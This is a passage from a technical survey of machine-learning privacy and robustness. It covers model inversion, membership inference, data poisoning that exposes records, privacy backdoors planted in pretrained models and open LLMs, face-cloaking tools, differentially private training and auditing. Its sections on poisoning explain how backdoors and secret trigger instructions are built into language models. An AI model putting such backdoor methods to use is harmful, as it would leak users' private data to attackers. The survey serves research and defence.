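| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS (disrupts gradients) | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID (disrupts gradients) | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Anti-adversarial | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Defences against adversarial examples had failed in the same way when attackers adapted to them. Anti-adversarial training was the exception here, though a future attack might do better against it.

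Measured leakage also depends on the evaluator. With the standard attack and evaluator, a network adversarially trained with a relatively large budget seemed to leak less than an ordinary one, with a reconstruction rate of 43.0% compared with 82.3%. When Smith and colleagues scored the same portraits with an adversarially trained evaluator, the order reversed, with rates of 90.1% for the robust network and 46.3% for the ordinary one.

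Each evaluator recognises more portraits from networks trained the way it was, so neither is neutral. A third measure compares each portrait with the person's real photographs, using the internal features of a separate face-recognition network. With the strongest attack on each network, the ordinary network's portraits were closest to the photographs, at a distance of 0.71, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for two adversarially trained networks. The evidence that removing robust features protects faces is therefore stronger than the evidence that adversarial training exposes them more than ordinary training does.

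Some older work supports the second claim. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that reconstructions of a handwritten 2 looked more like the real digit when they came from an adversarially trained network. Smith and colleagues also found that a robust network's gradients visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth, which helps an attacker whose generator can produce only realistic faces.

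They then tested the July formula on defences and training methods that had not been used to fit it. Its R² fell from 0.95 to 0.32. Re-estimating the formula's coefficients on networks with the original defences raised it to 0.60, and then switching to the stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluator raised it to 0.74. Robustness helps predict reconstruction across a wider range of networks, but less accurately than the original result suggested.

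Robustness can also protect against inversion if the attacker sees only the model's answers. Black-box inversion works by tracking small changes in those answers as the input changes. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses certified robustness to keep the answer the same for all inputs near the one submitted, which is meant to hide these changes. An attacker who has the weights doesn't need them, because they can compute the gradient directly.

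### Whether better generalisation removes the conflict

More data and better generalisation should make membership inference harder, because the attack exploits differences in how a model behaves on training records and new ones. When Song and colleagues trained a small ordinary network on a fifth of CIFAR-10, their attack was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the larger network trained on all of it. A provable defence raised the attack's accuracy on the small dataset to as much as 78.5%.

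Jebreel and colleagues found that standard techniques against overfitting substantially weakened the reference-model attack on ordinary networks. Starting from a network already trained on a large public dataset weakened the attack further and improved accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in the membership studies were trained on at most 50,000 photographs, while the best current robust networks also use millions of generated images. If those images narrow the gap in performance between training and test images under adversarial attack, they should also reduce leakage, but the membership studies did not test this.

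Higher test accuracy does not guarantee less leakage. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less certain labels. Clean accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.2%, but the share of training examples identified as such also rose, from 34.2% to 39.2%. Across several such techniques on CIFAR-10, the correlation between leakage and the gap between training and test accuracy was only 0.22 under the reference-model attack, compared with 0.71 under a simpler one. Jebreel and colleagues found a strong relationship between leakage and the gap in loss. A network can classify training and test images almost equally well and still be far more confident about the training images.

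Better generalisation is less promising as a defence against model inversion, because the features that make a face recognisable also help a network classify new photographs. Smith and colleagues tested MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images. MixUp raised clean accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 97.1%, but their strongest attack still reconstructed 90.6% of the faces. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making a network easier to fool.

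The inversion results mainly concern face recognition, where each class is one person, and attackers who have the model's weights and a generator suited to the task. Membership inference is a more direct threat to loan applicants, but the evidence on robust models comes from images. Li and colleagues ran the reference-model attack on shopping and location records, but didn't test adversarial training there because such data have no standard definition of an adversarial example.

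## How poisoned data can expose or shield personal records

The leaks described so far come from models trained on unpoisoned data. An attacker who can add a few records to the training set can make the model reveal much more about somebody else's record. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this by making the model's behaviour depend heavily on that one record.

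### Making one record decisive

Membership inference works only if the model behaves differently depending on whether the person's record was in the training set. Adding copies of the record doesn't help, because the model would become very confident about it in either case, and the two cases would be harder to tell apart.

A nearest-neighbour classifier shows what works instead. It stores the training set and gives each new input the most common label among the k closest records. Say the lender uses k = 3, and the attacker is interested in an applicant who repaid her loan. The attacker adds three records:

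- an exact copy of hers, labelled "will repay"
- an exact copy of hers, labelled "will default"
- a record that differs from hers very slightly, labelled "will default"

The attacker then submits her details to the finished classifier.

| Her record | Labels of the three closest records | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| In the training set | repay (her own), repay, default | Will repay |
| Not in the training set | repay, default, default (the near copy) | Will default |

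Her record breaks the tie between the two exact copies, so the attacker can answer the question with certainty from one query, provided no other applicant's record is as close to hers as the near copy. If the attacker had added three correctly labelled copies, the prediction would be "will repay" either way.

A neural network doesn't have such a clean tie to break, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The network learns the wrong label, but if the training data also includes the correctly labelled original, that outlier pulls the prediction back towards the true label. For one photograph of a ship, networks gave the true label a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% for networks that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% for the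 others.

The researchers tried this on 250 CIFAR-10 images, using the reference-model attack of Carlini, Chien and colleagues. Adding eight poisoned copies per target, or 0.03% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When the attack was set to identify half of the members, poisoning cut the share of non-members it wrongly flagged from 24% to 0.05%. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the researchers were attacking all 250 images at once, with up to 4,000 poisoned examples.

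Poisoning reduces privacy most for ordinary records. Four poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of images that were hardest to identify, but hardly changed the 73% rate for the 5% that were easiest. People therefore can't rely on having a record that resembles everyone else's to protect them.

Poisoning also lets an attacker identify members with less computation. The simple loss attack, which needs no reference models, is normally useless at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 16 poisoned copies of each target, it identified 43% of members at that rate.

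Limiting the influence of individual records weakens the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues capped each record's loss at 1 during training, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. But the cap barely affected the attack without poisoning.

### Hidden attributes and secret numbers

The same approach can reveal a detail about a person that the attacker doesn't know. One test used demographic records of 48,842 people and a network that predicted whether each earned more than $50,000. The attacker knew everything in the target's record except gender, and added mislabelled copies of the record with each possible gender. With 16 poisoned records, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 1% to 30%. Without poisoning, the attack was less accurate than guessing gender from the person's other details.

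For language models, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text, each after a particular passage, and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker gave a model the passage and ranked all one million possible numbers by how much more probability it assigned to each than models trained without the secret did. The poison consisted of 64 copies of the passage, each followed by zeros. This trained the model to assign high probability to a wrong continuation, so the true number stood out as an exception. The median number of guesses needed to find it fell from 9,018 to 230.

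That result requires an attacker who can choose the text that precedes the secret, as someone who designs a form might. When the attacker could not choose that text, 64 poisoned examples reduced the average number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of only about 3.5.

### Joint training under encryption

Two hospitals that can't share patient records might still train a model together using secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let parties compute a result from their combined data without showing that data to each other. The protocol guarantees that nobody learns more than the finished model reveals, but it doesn't limit how much the model reveals. A dishonest hospital can follow every step correctly and still increase the leakage by contributing data chosen for that purpose.

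Tramèr and colleagues simulated this with two parties that each contributed 12,500 CIFAR-10 images. The dishonest party gave all its images the same label, which turned most of the other party's images into outliers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 16% of the honest party's images, up from 9% without poisoning. When it identified half of them, it wrongly flagged 3% of non-members, down from 24%. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the victim's records in advance. The identical labels would be obvious in the raw data, but the encryption prevents the honest party from inspecting it.

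Federated learning carries a similar risk. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to a central server, which averages them. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) made one of ten participants malicious. Between 83 and 100 of the 100 secrets held by the others became easy to extract from the shared model, depending on the language model used. The researchers tried four defences on one small model. Two failed to remove the malicious updates, one removed them along with several honest ones, and one removed only the malicious ones.

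### Secrets the attacker has never seen

The malicious participant in that experiment controlled its own training. The same paper tests a weaker attacker who can only contribute data. This attacker knows the format of the secret, such as a sentence that gives a named person's social security number, but not the number itself. The poison makes the model assign low probability to other numbers, so the model memorises the true one when it trains on the victim's data.

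Al Mamun and colleagues report that this attack recovered up to 86% of secrets from language models, but their detailed results vary more widely. Across nine models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, the share of secrets to which a model gave a probability above 50% ranged from 54% for the smallest to 100% for two of the three Llama models. Without poison, the share was at most 1%. Poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on standard benchmarks.

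The conditions favoured the attacker. The models were trained for 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation. The attacker also needed 100 crafted records for each secret and a model with the same architecture as the victim's.

Training with differential privacy stopped the model from producing the secret directly. The researchers then ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the model's loss rises when a few digits change. They report that this method recovers the secret despite differential privacy, while the model remains useful. The table shows their results for one secret in a poisoned model with 124 million parameters. The score is the number of standard deviations between the true number and the average wrong candidate.

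| ε | Model's loss on new text | Score of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 |
| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 |

The true number ranked first only in the last two rows, where ε is infinite. An infinite ε allows any amount of leakage, so those models were trained with some noise but had no privacy guarantee. The attack therefore didn't break differential privacy. Even at ε = 10, a very weak guarantee that lets probabilities change by a factor of about 22,000, the true number scored below the average wrong one.

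The researchers' practical warning still partly holds. Every model with a finite ε predicted text much worse than the model in the last row. A developer who reduces the noise until the model works well may have no protection, even though the training procedure is nominally private.

### Pretrained models that trap data

An attacker can also tamper with a model before the victim's data reaches it. Many developers download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on private records. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered the weights of such models to create "data traps", which are network units that stay inactive for almost every input. When a fine-tuning record activates a trap, the ordinary gradient update writes a copy of that record into the unit's weights. The same update switches the unit off, so later training doesn't overwrite the copy.

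Anyone who can read the fine-tuned weights can then recover the record. The researchers reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples from image and text transformers this way. When they could only query the model, they could still tell with 100% accuracy whether a record had been in the fine-tuning data, and for simpler networks they recovered whole inputs. Their attacks assume that the victim updates all of the model's weights, which developers with limited computing power often avoid.

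The traps also undermine the common argument that a large ε is safe because real attacks reveal far less than the theory allows. Feng and Tramèr built an attack that reveals almost as much as the theory allows, so they consider budgets such as ε > 9 unsafe when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source. In a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) poisoned pretrained models to make membership inference on the fine-tuning data more successful. Their attack is easier to mount because it requires only queries, but it reveals less.

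Large language models can also be poisoned to leak private data. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated a dishonest company that releases an open model. Before release, they trained the model to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction. This behavior persisted after fine-tuning and extended to the new data. After a developer fine-tuned a model on 5,000 private examples, the company could recover up to 76.3% of the questions word for word by querying the developer's product. If the company knew every opening word used in the questions, the figure rose to 94.9%.

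The attack depends on fine-tuning that teaches the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which was the default in several popular tools. Training only on the answers should therefore remove much of the risk. Testing for the backdoor by asking the model to repeat its training data, and checking whether it does so unusually well, is less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense phrase as the secret instruction, that phrase recovered 35.9% of the questions, while an ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, close to the 4.6% for an untampered model. Longer fine-tuning could make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced it but often made the model much less useful.

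### Making membership tests give wrong answers

Poisoned data can also hide the fact that a record was in the training data, or make it seem that an absent record was included. This matters because people have begun to treat membership inference as evidence. An author might use it to argue that a company trained on a copyrighted book, and an auditor might use it to check that a company's training data included a minority group.

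Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that someone who can plant text in the training data can reverse the results of tests for whether a given text was in that data. They count a text as a member if the training data contains something close enough to it, such as a passage that shares a run of seven tokens with it. An attacker can make an absent text look present by planting passages that share no such run with it but affect the model in much the same way. To make a present text look absent, the attacker replaces the matching passage with one that still shares a run of seven tokens but has little else in common with the text.

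The researchers fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 test passages. Without poison, the best membership test had an AUC of 64.7%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. With poison, its AUC was 8.9%, so a text in the training data scored lower than one outside it about 91% of the time. Someone who knew about the poison could reverse the test's results, but a judge wouldn't know which texts an attacker had targeted.

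Better tests don't solve the problem. Define a test's advantage as the average score it gives to members minus the average score it gives to non-members. Mangaokar and colleagues proved that

advantage without poison + advantage with poison ≤ imitation error

The imitation error measures how much the poison's effect on the score differs from the effect of the text it imitates. If the imitation is perfect and a test has an advantage of 0.3 on clean data, its advantage on poisoned data is at most −0.3. A test that is more sensitive to the training data is therefore easier to mislead. This mostly held in the experiments, where the test that was best on clean data was often among the worst on poisoned data.

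The experiments covered only fine-tuning, so it remains unclear how much poison an attacker would need to mislead a test of a model's pretraining data. Hiding a record from these tests also doesn't by itself protect the person, because the record is still in the training set and anyone with access to the data can read it.

### Perturbing one's own pictures

Some people poison data to protect themselves. Fawkes, a free tool from a University of Chicago laboratory, slightly alters a person's photographs before that person posts them. A face-recognition system trained on the altered photographs should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in new, unaltered ones. The same laboratory later released two tools for artists. Glaze alters artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns a different style, and Nightshade makes a generator associate words with the wrong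 kind of picture.

All three tools have the disadvantage that the user must choose the perturbation before posting the picture. A company can save the picture and train a better model on it years later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made this argument in 2021 against tools meant to block face recognition. They showed that such perturbations generally fail against later models, even models that nobody trained to resist them, as *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

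Recent tests of Fawkes support the argument. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues ran it at its strongest setting against ArcFace, a widely used recognition model. When they compared altered photographs with originals of the same person, Fawkes prevented a match only 2% of the time. They also trained a classifier on altered photographs and tested it on new, unaltered ones, which is the situation Fawkes was designed for. The classifier misidentified people 37% of the time, up from 17% without protection. When it only had to choose among people of the same race and gender, the error rate was 31%, up from 15%.

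Fawkes also failed to process 28% of the photographs because it couldn't find a face, and this happened most often with Asian women and Black men. In *AuraMask* (2026), three recognition models still matched 92.1%, 99.8% and 64.3% of faces that Fawkes had altered. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports that JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded photographs, weakens the protection further.

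Newer tools do better in their developers' tests. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.8% against six recognition models. But Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that many published success rates are too high because the tests don't align faces as a deployed system does, by rotating and scaling each one to a standard position before cropping it. Of the thirteen protection methods they surveyed, they could confirm only one, from 2021, whose developers tested it on aligned faces. Most developers resized the whole photograph or cropped a box around the face.

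They ran the same altered photographs through a realistic version of the process and counted how often an altered photograph no longer matched the original. This success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3% for a standard attack, but only from 92.9% to 86.0% for a stronger one. On three modern recognition models that neither attack had used to compute its changes, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its protection and the stronger one lost 20% to 69%.

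The main cause was that rotating and rescaling the face blurs a pattern designed for a different grid of pixels. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included these steps when calculating the perturbation, success rates against the unfamiliar models and a commercial service rose by 24 to 58 percentage points. A well-designed perturbation can therefore still work against current systems. These tests don't show how long the protection will last, and a user can't update a photograph that someone else has already saved.

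## How differential privacy limits both poisoning and leakage

Poisoning and membership inference both work only if a few records can noticeably change the trained model. Differential privacy limits how much any record can change it, including records that an attacker wrote. The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is a modified version of gradient descent, which Abadi and colleagues made practical in 2016.

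### One step of private training

The method makes two changes to ordinary training, as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) explain in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. It clips the gradients and adds noise to them. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. Clip each gradient. If its l-2 norm is above a limit C, scale it down to C without changing its direction.
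3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σ × C to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights as usual.
5. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

Suppose C is 1 and a mislabelled loan record has the gradient (30, 40), whose norm is 50. Clipping reduces the gradient to (0.6, 0.8), so the record moves the weights a fiftieth as far as it would in ordinary training. If σ is 1.55, the noise in each entry is typically larger than anything one record can contribute. Clipping alone guarantees no privacy, because without noise even a small change in the sum would be visible.

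The simplest accounting method, adding up the ε of every step, greatly overstates the total privacy loss because each record appears in only some of the batches and the noise in different steps is independent. According to Jagielski and colleagues, better accounting has reduced the proven ε by a factor of more than 1,000. When they trained a small network for 24 passes over 6,000 pictures of clothing, they needed σ = 5.02 for ε = 1, 1.55 for ε = 4 and 0.73 for ε = 16.

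The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 summary of results on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy was about 60% at ε = 1, and getting above 80% required an ε of about 8. Ordinary training reaches over 99%.

### From one record to many

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by one record. To cover a poisoner who adds k records, imagine adding them one at a time. Let D₀ be the clean data, D₁ the data with one poisoned record, and so on up to Dₖ. Each addition multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so

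Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

The factor grows exponentially with the number of records.

| Poisoned records | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Factor at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2,981 |
| 50 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |

S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the models that approve one applicant. Suppose training on clean data produces a model that approves the applicant 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1, eight poisoned records can raise this to at most 2.2%. With ε = 1, the limit is 2,981%, which is above 100% and so gives no protection. As with the voting defence, altering an existing record counts as two changes.

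The small allowance δ also grows, to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this adds about 1.7 percentage points to the limit for eight records.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) used the same argument in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* to find the fewest records an attacker needs. If the attacker measures failure by a positive loss, reducing its expected value by a factor of τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε records (ignoring δ). A tenfold reduction takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, but possibly only three at ε = 1. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which needed 250 documents. Limiting an attacker with 250 documents to a 2.7-fold reduction would require an ε of 0.004.

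The guarantee is much stronger against poisoners who want to expose somebody else's record. The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs that share all of the attacker's records and differ only in the victim's. Extra poison therefore doesn't weaken the victim's protection. Tramèr and colleagues used poison to identify 59% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Leaving δ aside, training with ε = 1 would limit that share to 0.27%, however many records the attacker added.

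### Poisoning private models in practice

Ma and colleagues attacked private linear models, which are made by adding noise to either the training loss or the finished weights. One model, with ε = 0.1, predicted whether patients had abnormal vertebrae. The attackers altered up to 100 of 310 records and shifted the model's predictions towards "normal" for ten chosen patients with abnormal vertebrae. The attacks became stronger as they altered more records or raised ε, but never did as much damage as the theoretical bound allows, so either private training protects better than the bound implies or stronger attacks exist.

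Oprea and Jagielski (2021) objected in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that this work never compared private models with ordinary ones. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and added five mislabelled copies of a target digit. The poison raised an ordinary model's loss on the target above its clean baseline. A poisoned private model's loss exceeded that same baseline by a median of 27 times as much at ε = 0.5 and 9 times as much at ε = 2.

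Much of that extra loss probably came from the noise, not the poison. The digits that were easiest to poison were also the ones private models most often got wrong (a correlation of −0.83). The result is consistent with the bound, which compares a poisoned private model with a clean private one. But a lender deciding whether to adopt private training as a defence needs the comparison with an ordinary model.

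Oprea and Jagielski also tried clipping without noise. At three of the four clipping limits they tested, the target was better off than under ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases. They suggest that clipping explains much of the resistance to poisoning that others had credited to differential privacy.

Private training did much better against a backdoor in a language model. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to classify sentences as positive or negative. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". The training set had 67,349 records in total, and the table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

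| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Clean accuracy was about 96% with ordinary training, 94% at ε = 8 and between 88% and 90% at ε = 1.

The group bound can't explain this pattern, although Waheed and colleagues say the pattern follows it. With 67 records and ε = 1, the bound allows the backdoor's success rate to rise by a factor of e^67, or about 10²⁹. More likely, clipping and noise mask the effect of a few poisoned records, but not the combined effect of hundreds that change the model in the same direction. Against this trigger, a filter that deletes out-of-place words worked better overall. It kept the success rate between about 7% and 8% at every number of poisoned records and lowered accuracy by about two points.

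### Using poison to test privacy claims

The group bound also works in reverse. If k poisoned records change the probability of some outcome by more than e^(kε), the training algorithm can't be ε-private. Jagielski and colleagues used this to audit private training:

1. Train several hundred models on clean data and several hundred on the same data with k poisoned records.
2. Apply a test to each model, such as whether its loss on the poisoned record is below a threshold.
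3. Let p₁ be the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and p₀ the share of clean models.
4. Conclude that ε is at least ln(p₁/p₀)/k, after allowing for sampling error.

For example, if one poisoned record raises the share of flagged models from 20% to 60%, ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The audit gives this lower limit on the true ε, and the privacy proof gives an upper limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper limit, there is a mistake in the proof or the software.

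Ordinary backdoors made poor audits because clipping weakened them. On the clothing pictures, a standard backdoor could show only that ε was at least 0.11, even when training used no noise and so had no privacy guarantee. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed poison that points along the direction in which the training data vary least, where even a small change is easy to detect. On shopping records, with a proven ε of 4, this poison gave a measured lower limit of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from membership inference.

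The remaining gap depends partly on the model's starting weights. The proofs hold for any starting weights, but random ones make the poison's effect harder to detect. With fixed starting weights, the best audit of the clothing model measured 0.89 against a proven ε of 4. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) chose the worst starting weights they could find. With a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10, and about 7 on both when they used only 1,000 records. Anyone who supplies a pretrained model chooses the starting weights, which is another reason for Feng and Tramèr's warning about untrusted sources.

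Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computation, so newer audits use a single training run. A coin toss decides whether each of many test records is included, and the auditor then guesses from the finished model which ones were. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes test records that are easier to detect, but one of its audits still measured an ε of only 0.39 for a network with a proven ε of 8. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports better results using a statistical model of how the test records affect the whole run. *Beyond Membership* (2025) adapts audits to the case where an attacker knows that one of two records was used and wants to know which.

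A low measured ε can mean either that the model is private or that the audit is weak. Modi and colleagues exploited this by designing a training method that does well on audits. After each pass through the data, it drops the few records in each class with the largest gradients. The size of a record's gradient depends only on that record and the current private model. Two datasets that differ by one record therefore still differ by at most one after the same number is dropped from each, so the proven ε doesn't change. The table shows the measured values for a proven ε of 10.

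| Planted record | Data | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | Digits | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Adversarial example | Digits | 3.03 | 0 |
| Adversarial example | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Least-variance poison | Digits | 3.46 | 0 |
| Least-variance poison | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter lowered test accuracy by less than one point in these tests. But these measurements rely on statistical shortcuts and are not formal limits. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the filtered models are more private than the proof shows, or the audits need to improve. They also tested planted records designed to get past their filter and report that it still reduced the measured ε. However, the only guarantee is ε = 10.

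### Turning robust estimators into private ones

In 2009, Dwork and Lei pointed out that robust statistics are a good starting point for private ones. A statistic that a few bad records can't move much also reveals little about any one record. The median is one such statistic. In the earlier two-class example, ten poisoned points barely moved a class's median but moved its mean a long way.

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. Suppose the lender wants to publish the median income of its applicants without exposing any of them. A simple version of the method has two steps:

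1. Give each possible answer a score, which is the smallest number of records someone would have to replace to make it the median.
2. Pick an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × score/2).

Replacing one applicant's record changes each score by at most 1, so it changes each answer's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The lender divides each weight by the total of all the weights to get a probability, and that total also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as differential privacy requires.

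The answer is usually accurate because a robust estimate moves far only if many records change, so bad answers have high scores. With ε = 1, an answer that requires 20 replacements gets 0.000045 times the weight of the true median. But a million such answers would together get 45 times its weight, and the lender would almost certainly publish one of them. If bad answers required at least 50 replacements, a million of them would together have almost no weight. The method therefore needs a limited range of answers and enough records. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with the number of quantities to estimate, so estimating more quantities requires more data.

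*From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) also gives a way to make any robust estimator private. It proves that, for problems with few quantities to estimate, the best achievable errors under robustness and under privacy are equivalent. However, the private version can take an impractical amount of computation even when the robust one is fast. Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including learning a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. Their method for that problem needs roughly d² records, ignoring constants and some other factors, while earlier fast, private and robust methods needed about d^3.5. For 100 dimensions, that is 10,000 records instead of 10 million. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) extends the approach to problems where the analyst starts with a prior belief about the answer.

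Privacy can also imply robustness through the group bound. Suppose a private estimator with ε = 1 gives a bad answer on clean data with probability e^(−100). After an attacker changes 90 records, that probability is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The argument requires an estimator that is extremely reliable on clean data. If it fails 1% of the time, the bound exceeds 100% after five changes and guarantees nothing.

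Privacy and robustness still differ. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out that privacy must hold for every possible dataset, while robustness only makes sense if the clean data follow an assumed distribution. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, whereas a robust method only has to resist outliers.

These results don't settle what happens with deep networks. The theorems concern quantities with a true value, such as an average, but many different sets of weights can make a network equally accurate. Nobody has a practical way to compute how many training records someone would have to replace to produce a given set of weights. The data requirements are also a problem, because even estimating an average privately in d dimensions takes a number of records that grows in proportion to d, and networks often have many more weights than training records.

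### Why private training doesn't stop adversarial examples

An evasion attack does not change the training data, so limiting the influence of training records does not guarantee protection against it. Suppose a lender ignores its records and approves anyone whose debt is below 0.300. This rule is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but an applicant with a debt of 0.301 can get approved by lowering that number slightly.

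The mathematics of differential privacy can still help if pixels take the place of records. Suppose a classifier adds noise to each image before it predicts, so that any change within the perturbation budget multiplies each label's probability by between e^(−ε) and e^ε. If the leading label has probability p and the runner-up has q, the leading label is sure to stay ahead when

p × e^(−ε) > q × e^ε, or p > e^(2ε) × q

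With p = 90% and q = 10%, this holds for any ε below 1.1. Lecuyer and colleagues developed an early certificate of this kind in 2018, and randomized smoothing later improved on it. The noise is added to the image at prediction time, so it does not protect the training data.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the relationship between robustness and privacy as an open question. It cites work by Dwork and Lei and by Lecuyer and colleagues suggesting that the two support each other, as well as studies by Tursynbek and colleagues (2020), Boenisch and colleagues (2021) and Wu and colleagues (2023) that found differential privacy can make models less robust.

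Some of this disagreement comes from using "robustness" to mean different things. Dwork and Lei studied corrupted data, and Lecuyer and colleagues studied noise added at prediction time. Neither result implies that private training makes a network harder to fool, so neither conflicts with evidence that it can make a network easier to fool.

Lower clean accuracy alone puts private networks at a disadvantage, because robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks with 60% clean accuracy at ε = 1 could have at most 60% robust accuracy, well below the 75% of the best adversarially trained networks. This doesn't mean private training makes correct predictions more fragile. Testing that would require comparing private and ordinary networks with similar clean accuracy, using attacks strong enough to rule out gradient masking.

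## How robust training spreads errors across classes and groups

Adversarial training tends to concentrate a model's remaining errors in a few classes, a problem that average accuracy hides.

### Cats and cars

CIFAR-10 has the same number of training photographs in each of its ten classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a version of ResNet-18 on it with and without adversarial training. The table shows the two classes with the highest error rates and the two with the lowest when the network was trained without it. The attacks had a budget of 8/255.

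| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Robust accuracy, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training | 17.3% | 33.6% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 23.5 percentage points for cats and only 4.3 for cars, yet it improved robustness almost four times as much for cars as for cats. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a larger network, images of house numbers, an l-2 perturbation budget or randomized smoothing.

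Whether adversarial training made the model less fair depends on the measure. The difference in clean error between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. But adversarial training roughly tripled both error rates, so their ratio fell only slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. The wider gap might therefore be only a side effect of lower overall accuracy. Xu and colleagues addressed this possibility with a simple case in which average accuracy hardly changes.

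### Why the harder class can lose more

Suppose a classifier has one input and two equally common classes. The easy class has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has its centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier labels inputs below a single threshold "easy" and those above it "hard". The best threshold is −0.34, where the two bell curves have the same height. Moving it slightly in either direction would misclassify as many more points of one class as it corrected in the other.

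If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.5, the worst attack moves easy points up and hard points down, so adversarial training in effect fits classes centred on −1.5 and 1.5. At the old threshold, the easy class's narrow curve is now twice as high as before, while the hard class's wide curve is only 30% higher. Raising the threshold therefore removes more errors on easy points than it adds on hard ones, and the new best threshold is −0.08.

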